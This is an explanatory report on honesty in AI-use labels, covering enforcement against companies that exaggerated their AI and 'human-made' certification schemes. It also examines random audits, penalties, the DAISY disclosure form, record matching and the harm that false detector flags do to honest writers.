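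The National Law Review reports a suggestion that the state work with AI labs instead of relying mainly on employers' own reports. Labs can see how businesses use their models, but they benefit from the belief that their products replace expensive labour, so, like employers, they have a stake in what gets reported. The governor had taken no public position on the bill by late summer, and bills from this session may remain undecided until the end of December, according to Seyfarth (2026).

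### What happens to companies that exaggerate their AI?

A layoff has many causes, so a company's claim that AI was responsible is hard to disprove. It is easier to disprove a claim that a product runs on AI when people are doing the work. American authorities have brought several cases over product claims like this, using ordinary laws against fraud and deceptive advertising.

| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities said | Outcome |
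|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments | It had no such capability | $225,000 penalty, March 2024 |
| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company | Its voice AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help, which workers abroad provided | Order to stop, with no fine, January 2025 |
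| Nate, a shopping app | Its AI completed purchases on any online shop | Contractors, many in the Philippines, completed them by hand | Fraud charges against its founder, April 2025 |
| Workado, which sold an AI detector | The detector was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | Order to stop making unsupported claims, August 2025 |

Delphia and Presto settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, without admitting or denying its claims. The charges against Nate's founder are allegations, but they describe the clearest case of human work sold as automation. Prosecutors said investors put more than $40 million into the company while its true automation rate was effectively zero, and that the founder restricted employees' access to the rate. Nate ran out of money and sold its assets in 2023, leaving investors with almost nothing.

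Presto's case is less extreme because its software did part of the job. Presto exaggerated by describing human-assisted software as a replacement for human order-takers, the reverse of the reclassification described earlier.

Workado's detector was right 53% of the time on a two-way question, barely better than a coin toss. This matters because publishers and platforms use detectors to check other people's labels. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that brought the case, said the company had built the tool for academic writing but advertised it for text of all kinds.

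These cases can't show how common AI washing is, since regulators choose which companies to pursue. In 2019, the London investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies and found no evidence that AI was important to the products of about 40% of them. It also found that AI start-ups tended to raise 15–50% more money than other software companies. But outside websites had classified many of the start-ups, so some of the 40% may never have claimed to use AI. The count is also old, and adding a real language model to a product is now cheap, so a start-up today is more likely to exaggerate how much its AI does than to have none.

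The fines look small beside these rewards. If a company had a 5% chance of being caught, a $225,000 penalty would have an expected cost of only $11,250. Criminal charges are a stronger deterrent because the founder personally risks prison, whereas a company can pay a fine out of the money it raised.

AI washing is often easier to expose than hidden AI use because someone has to employ the people who secretly do the work. That leaves wage records, shift schedules and staff who know the truth, while a novelist who uses a chatbot alone at home may leave no witnesses.

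### What does a "human-made" mark prove?

Readers of novels are a different audience from investors, and many value AI work less, as the experiments on the label penalty found. Authors therefore want a way to say that they wrote their books themselves. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, the largest professional organisation for writers in the United States, launched a "Human Authored" certification, at first only for its members.

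An author registers the book, states that a person wrote the text, and signs a licence to use the Guild's trademarked logo on the cover. The Guild allows minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling and grammar. The author's statement concerns the text, so a novelist who asked a chatbot for plot ideas and then wrote every sentence could apparently still qualify.

The Guild takes the author's word for this. Readers can look up a certified book in a public database, but that only confirms that the author registered it. Like a Content Credential, the mark identifies who made a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. If an author turns out to have lied, the Guild can withdraw the licence and take legal action over the logo.

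Not By AI, a private scheme, offers badges to creators who estimate that people made at least 90% of their content. A 300-page book could therefore contain 30 AI-generated pages and still carry a badge, which is probably not what most readers would take "not by AI" to mean.

Some people have already passed off AI work as human without using a certificate. In early 2025 an Italian publisher brought out *Hypnocracy*, a book on power and manipulation credited to an invented Hong Kong philosopher, Jianwei Xun. Andrea Colamedici, named in the book as its translator, had produced it with the help of AI models. The magazine L'Espresso revealed that April that Xun was fictitious, and Colamedici described the deception as a philosophical experiment.

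In mid-2025, an X account claiming to represent the Velvet Sundown, the invented band mentioned earlier, insisted that people had written the band's songs. The person behind the account then admitted to having no connection with the band, whose own Spotify profile soon described it as a "synthetic music project". No certification scheme could have prevented an impostor from making this false claim of human work, but one would at least have let listeners check whether the songs were certified.

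### Is human work easier to certify than AI work is to label?

Cheating is easier to check for when a scheme labels human work than when it labels AI use, because the inspector has fewer items to examine. In the opening section's example of 1,000 items, an inspector looking for hidden AI use has to search 903 unlabelled items. Suppose instead that the makers of 200 human-made items apply for a human-made mark, and so do ten people who used AI. The inspector then has 210 items to check, all submitted voluntarily.

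That lets the organiser refuse to certify anyone who won't provide drafts, notes or a document's editing history, a power that platforms and regulators mostly lack. It can also publish the names of people who cheat, which should worry an author who depends on readers' trust. A false mark is a false statement in an advert, so American regulators could pursue it under the same laws they used against AI washing.

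But the evidence of human authorship is no better than before. A writer can retype generated text by hand, and a chatbot can produce a set of fake rough drafts. Detectors are of limited help. Suppose 200 of 10,000 certified books are AI-written. A detector that caught 40% of those and wrongly flagged 0.22% of the rest would flag 80 AI-written books and about 22 human-written ones. More than a fifth of the flags would be false, so the organiser would need to ask for drafts before withdrawing a mark.

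The reward for cheating may be small at first. In the earlier example, buyers would pay 100 for human work and about 95 for an unlabelled item, so a trusted human-made mark adds about 5. If the chance of exposure is one in 20, being exposed would have to cost a cheat 100, the full value of the work, to make faking the mark unprofitable. If AI's share of all items rose to 60%, the mark would add about 10, and the necessary loss would double.

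A successful mark would also put pressure on people who don't use it. Suppose there were no AI labels, and the mark appeared on 600 of 700 human-made items and 10 of 300 AI-made ones. Of the 390 unmarked items, 290, or 74%, would be AI-made, so buyers would be right to suspect them. But the other 100 would be the work of people who hadn't heard of the scheme, couldn't afford it or had thrown away their drafts.

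## What would keep the labels honest?

Most AI labels rely on declarations that nobody checks. Checking every item would cost too much, but checking a random sample is enough to estimate how many labels are missing. This may also make people more honest, because anyone's work could be in the sample.

### Random audits

Suppose an auditor picks 400 unlabelled items at random from a platform, investigates each one and finds 40 that needed a label. The estimated share of unlabelled items that need one is 10%, with a margin of error of

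1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 percentage points either way. A sample of 400 says almost as much about ten million items as about ten thousand, so audits are relatively cheap for large platforms.

Coverage can be low even if only 10% of unlabelled items should have labels. If a platform has 10,000 correctly labelled items and 90,000 unlabelled ones, about 9,000 labels are missing, so only 53% of the items that need a label have one.

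Real checkers also make mistakes. Suppose this one misses half of the items that need a label and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The formula used earlier for AI detectors then puts the share of items that need a label at (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01), or about 18%.

| | Perfect checker | Checker that misses half and wrongly flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Correct flags | 40 | About 37 |
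| Items that needed a label but got no flag | 0 | About 37 |
| Estimated share needing a label | 10% (7–13%) | 18% (12–24%) |

Coverage is then only about 38%. The estimate also depends heavily on how many cases the checker catches. The share rises to 23% if it catches 40% of cases instead of 50%, and falls to 15% if it catches 60%. Auditors should therefore test their checker on items of known origin and publish its error rates with the result.

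The IRS, the American tax authority, has to make a similar correction. It audits a random sample of tax returns, but some examiners find more unreported income than others, so it estimates what the best examiner would have found. This raised its estimate of individuals' underreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014–16, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). The corrected figure could still be too low if even the best examiners miss some kinds of evasion, or too high if strict examiners sometimes see evasion where there is none.

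Audits can also change behaviour. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which the Danish tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Those it audited reported substantially more income the following year. Letters threatening an audit also raised reported income, and raised it more when the stated chance of an audit was higher.

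An audit is less useful if the auditor depends on the firm being audited. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must hire private firms to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of reports under this system falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked 20% of their readings without warning. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, and the factories cut their pollution.

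The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But New York's audits of hiring software have much the same weakness as Gujarat's old system, because the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

Random audits are also easy to cut when money is short or the results are embarrassing. In 1994, random samples showed that 48% of American food products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Yet *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two agencies responsible for food labels stopped random sampling. The IRS's random sample shrank from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 a year, which officials blamed on declining resources. A law requiring regular audits and published results would make the audits harder to drop quietly.

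A platform could game an audit by choosing a flattering sample, so someone outside the company should choose the sample. Irfan also wants platforms to publish a "false reassurance rate", the share of people who draw the wrong conclusion from a label or its absence.

### What carries over from Medicare?

Medicare cuts every private plan's risk scores by the same percentage to offset heavy coding. A similar adjustment can correct a statistic about AI use, but not a label on a single item. Someone who knows that AI made 18% of a site's unlabelled pictures still can't tell whether a particular photograph of a flood is real. The IRS likewise can't bill any particular taxpayer for the $133 billion that its correction added.

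An estimate can still be enough to penalise a firm that handles many items. If a regulator's audit suggests that 18% of an advertising agency's 5,000 unlabelled adverts needed a label, the regulator could fine the agency for about 900 missing labels without identifying them all. Using the bottom of the margin of error, about 12%, would reduce the number to 600 and protect the agency from an unlucky sample. Medicare's plan to recover money this way failed in court because of how Medicare had adopted it, so a labelling law should authorise the method explicitly.

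Medicare also stopped paying extra for some of the codes that insurers could most easily manipulate. AI labels could likewise drop distinctions that nobody can check, as Valve did when it stopped asking about coding tools. Rewards for whistleblowers would also carry over to AI labels wherever a company's staff know how it used AI.

### Penalties that reflect the chance of discovery

The arithmetic given earlier suggests setting the fine according to what the person gained and how hard the offence was to discover.

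The EU's maximum fine grows with a company's turnover, but a California law that requires AI developers to describe their training data relies on general consumer law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues note that an honest description could also expose a developer to copyright or privacy lawsuits. Some developers may therefore decide that breaking the disclosure rule is safer. To prevent this, the penalty has to outweigh everything a developer would lose by being honest, including through lawsuits.

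However, large fines also hurt people who did nothing wrong. In the earlier example, deterring concealment with a 5% chance of discovery required a fine of 350 on work worth 100. If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of human-made items and nobody could appeal, honest creators would lose an average of 3.5 per item. At a fine above 2,000, their average loss would exceed the 20 that a label costs, so some would falsely label their own work as AI.

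Raising the chance of discovery is safer than raising the fine, as long as it doesn't produce more false flags. Regulators could also keep the largest fines for people who can be shown to have lied, and reduce fines for anyone who corrects a label before being caught. But if only knowing violations are punished, an agency can avoid liability by never asking its freelancers about AI, so it should have to ask and keep a record of the answers.

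### Someone else can report it

People report their income to tax authorities much more honestly when an employer or bank reports it separately. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts Danish tax evasion at 0.3% for income that third parties report and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports. In the United States, according to GAO, people misreport about 1% of income subject to substantial third-party reporting and 55% of income subject to little or none.

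Some of this gap may arise because self-employed people have more complicated accounts and make more honest mistakes. But the gap is wide enough to strongly support placing labelling duties on toolmakers and platforms as well as authors. A company whose image generator marks its output is in a similar position to an employer reporting wages, since it knows how the picture was made and loses less than the user if the picture carries a label.

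The comparison also suggests a limit, because third parties report about 95% of Danish income, whereas many AI tools add no mark. Users who want to avoid a label can switch to one of these tools or pay someone to remove the mark. A toolmaker may also worry about losing these users to competitors. Requiring platforms to read and display marks is more promising against neglect than against deliberate avoidance, and neglect seems to explain many of the labels missing in tests.

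To avoid false labels like the ones Meta put on retouched photographs, the toolmaker's mark also has to describe the edit. This takes more work and reveals more about the user.

### Asking about each task

A general question such as "Did you use AI?" lets people give the least embarrassing true answer. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) tested a form that asks academic authors how much they used AI for six activities: brainstorming, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and language editing. Authors choose none, low, medium or high for each activity and can add details. The form then generates a disclosure statement, which they can edit.

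Thirty-one authors wrote a disclosure for one of their own papers, first unaided and then with the form. Of the six details the researchers checked for, such as the tool's name and the purpose of its use, the unaided statements included an average of 1.9 and those written with the form included 4.4. Only 13% of authors indicated how much AI had done when writing unaided, compared with 74% when using the form. They felt no less comfortable about submitting the fuller statements.

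One author's unaided statement mentioned only "grammar edits". After using the form, the same author also disclosed that AI had drafted or rewritten some of the text and generated or revised several figures or tables. Another author had seen no need for a disclosure until the form prompted them to reconsider translation tools and advanced grammar checkers. These cases suggest that specific questions can reduce both confusion and convenient omissions.

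However, everyone used the form second, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The researchers also measured whether statements were complete, not whether they were true, and the authors had nothing at stake because they weren't submitting the papers. An author who wants to hide something can still choose "low" for everything.

Authors may be most tempted to leave out early AI help when they think a paper is important. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues that disclosure carries little risk for minor work but more when the work might be significant. It also describes how authors come to see early conversations with AI as mere scaffolding they later replaced. A separate question about brainstorming makes these conversations harder to leave out, because the author has to mention them or choose "none".

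Filling in the form takes only about 5–10 minutes, but people may still skip it. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026), a review of university policies, cites a business school where 74% of students did not complete a compulsory AI declaration. A submission system could refuse work without a declaration, though some people would then click through the form without thinking.

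Some boundaries will remain blurred however carefully the form is worded. In an informal test, Matsubara asked an AI tool to "check grammar" and to "edit" the same kind of text and got nearly identical results. Readers learn more from the actual instruction than from the phrase "language editing". Matsubara's own declaration quotes the instruction given to ChatGPT, "edit only grave errors, while preserving my writing style".

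### Keeping drafts and logs

Even honest authors can forget what AI contributed. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had worked partly with AI often couldn't remember a week later which ideas and sentences were their own. Matsubara, who revises a manuscript about 20 times, expects the same problem after many rounds of AI edits. Saved drafts and chat logs would help authors remember and give an investigator more evidence than the finished text does.

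California already requires police departments to keep AI drafts of reports. Logs can also help show whether a human reviewer did any real work. These records are most reliable when the software creates them automatically and the person under review can't change them. Ansari points out that a student working at home can produce fake drafts after finishing an essay. A timestamp from the university would show that the drafts existed before a certain date, but not who wrote them.

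A conversation about the work is harder to fake. Of the 55 policy documents that Ansari reviewed, 21 mention checking how students worked or questioning them in person. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, similarly argues that researchers should be able to understand and defend every claim they contribute. But someone may be able to explain a paragraph that AI wrote, so questioning tests understanding better than it tests whether the label is accurate. Oral checks also take a lot of staff time and can disadvantage people who are less fluent in the language.

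Logs can also expose private information, such as the identity of a journalist's confidential source or details about a doctor's patients. Researchers who helped design the disclosure form worried that logging would turn reflection into monitoring. A reasonable compromise is for authors to keep their own logs and show only the relevant parts in a dispute. They could still delete awkward conversations, so a log with gaps shouldn't be enough to clear anyone.

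### Comparing two records

When two parties separately record the same fact, an auditor can look for disagreements without investigating every case. American drug and device companies must report what they pay doctors, and the government publishes the figures in a database called Open Payments. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors* (Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues, 2023) compared the database with the declarations of doctors who had written guidelines on eye care. Of 149 declarations of no financial ties, 81 (54%) conflicted with payments in the database.

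These 81 disagreements are reasons to ask questions, but they don't prove that anyone lied. Many doctors wrote several guidelines, so the researchers counted them more than once. In 16 of the 81 cases, the payments came to less than $100. Companies also make reporting errors, and may list a payment that the doctor declined.

*Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations*, which made the same comparison for surgeons' conference talks, reports that 88% of authors properly disclosed significant conflicts, but this figure includes authors who had none to disclose. Of the 165 who had one, only 83 (50%) disclosed anything, and 37 of those left a payment off their slide. Anyone publishing error rates for AI labels could make the same mistake. If 5% of adverts need a label and none has one, 95% of adverts would still count as correctly labelled.

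Some such pairs already exist for AI, including what companies tell the state about layoffs and what they tell investors. Comparing authors' declarations with AI companies' usage records would be more powerful but far more intrusive. It would also miss people who used another account or ran a model on their own computer. Matching records is laborious, and the conference study had to exclude 57% of the authors in its sample.

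People may make their accounts match once they know about the comparison. A company could easily give the same false reason for a layoff to the state and to investors. The comparison works best when the second record comes from someone who doesn't benefit from the lie.

### Making honesty cheaper

Rule-makers can also reduce the penalty for disclosing AI use honestly. In November 2026, two medical research journals announced that every paper they publish must include an AI disclosure statement. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* that there should be "no 'penalty' for using AI" and that authors must name the tools they used and the tasks they used them for.

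Requiring a statement in every paper should help, because authors who used AI won't stand out for having one, and those who want to hide it will have to write something false instead of staying silent. The announcement's own disclosure lists Jackson's use of Google searches, "which provide AI overviews". If every paper lists such minor uses, readers may start to ignore the statements.

Matsubara wants journals to promise that permitted and accurately disclosed AI use won't affect acceptance. Many journals already make a similar promise about whether authors pay to make their articles free to read. Editors could make the promise more credible by hiding the AI statement from reviewers until the reviewers have judged the paper. They could also publish acceptance rates for papers with and without disclosed AI use, though a difference in the rates could also reflect the quality of the papers.

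Nobody seems to have tested whether such promises increase honest disclosure. Editors also can't control what readers think. Mirończuk cites an experiment in which 402 Americans trusted a researcher less for delegating work to a language model than for delegating it to a PhD student. An editor's promise is therefore more useful to authors who mainly fear rejection than to those who fear for their reputation.

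### What happens to people who are wrongly flagged?

Stricter checking will lead to more false accusations unless the checks also become more accurate. Ansari cites a 2023 test in which AI detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English writers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by native writers. Of the 23 policy documents that took a position on detectors, 16 rejected them and only one required them.

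Those detectors are old, and newer ones do far better. Evanko and Di Natale's false positive rate for scientific abstracts was only 0.22%. But a low average can hide a much higher rate for one group. At 0.22%, 22 of 10,000 honest authors would be falsely flagged. If 2,000 of the 10,000 were non-native speakers and all 22 flags fell on them, the rate for that group would be 1.1%. Detector companies should publish separate error rates for native and non-native writers.

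False flags also make up a larger share of all flags when undeclared AI use is rare. If only 1% of unlabelled items needed a label, the imperfect checker in the audit example would flag about six of the 400, four of them by mistake. These mistakes do little damage to an audit, which can correct its total, but they do a lot of harm to the four people if each is fined.

Some writers may also simplify their prose so that it doesn't look machine-written, which a critic cited by Mirończuk calls a "style tax". Treating a flag only as a reason to ask questions would reduce the harm, but the writer would still face the stress and work of answering. The accused person should see the evidence, be able to respond with drafts or an explanation, and keep the disputed work online in the meantime unless it could cause serious harm.

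### Should labels describe deception instead?

Sceptics think all this effort goes into answering the wrong question. An opinion piece that Ansari examines argues that asking students how much AI they used produces little useful information and encourages a culture of confession. If a university needs to know what students can do unaided, it should watch them work unaided. For news and politics, the equivalent is to label deceptive content, whether the deception comes from AI, ordinary editing software or a misleading caption.

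This approach would spare the photographer who removed a speck of dust and catch the genuine photograph presented as showing a different flood. It would also end most arguments about whether work is "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated". It may also protect viewers better, since in experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues the label "Manipulated" reduced belief in misleading posts about twice as much as "AI-generated" did.

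A deception label is even harder to apply honestly than an AI label. People who upload a fake war video won't declare that it is deceptive, and no watermark can show that a caption is false. Someone has to judge what the post means and whether it is true, which is slow and politically contentious. An AI label only requires knowing whether AI was involved, which a mark in the file can sometimes show.

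People also care about origin when nothing in the content is false. Someone who buys a poem may want to know whether a person wrote it, and readers of a medical paper may want to know whether AI generated some of the data. Jackson and colleagues justify their rule as transparency for readers and don't suggest that AI use is wrong. Even by the sceptics' standards, selling an AI-written poem to someone who believes a person wrote it can be deceptive.

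The better choice therefore depends on why people want the label. A university that wants to know whether a student understands statistics can set a supervised exam and stop asking about AI. A news platform should give its most prominent warnings to misleading content, however it was made. An art shop whose customers pay for human work still needs a label about origin and a way to check it.
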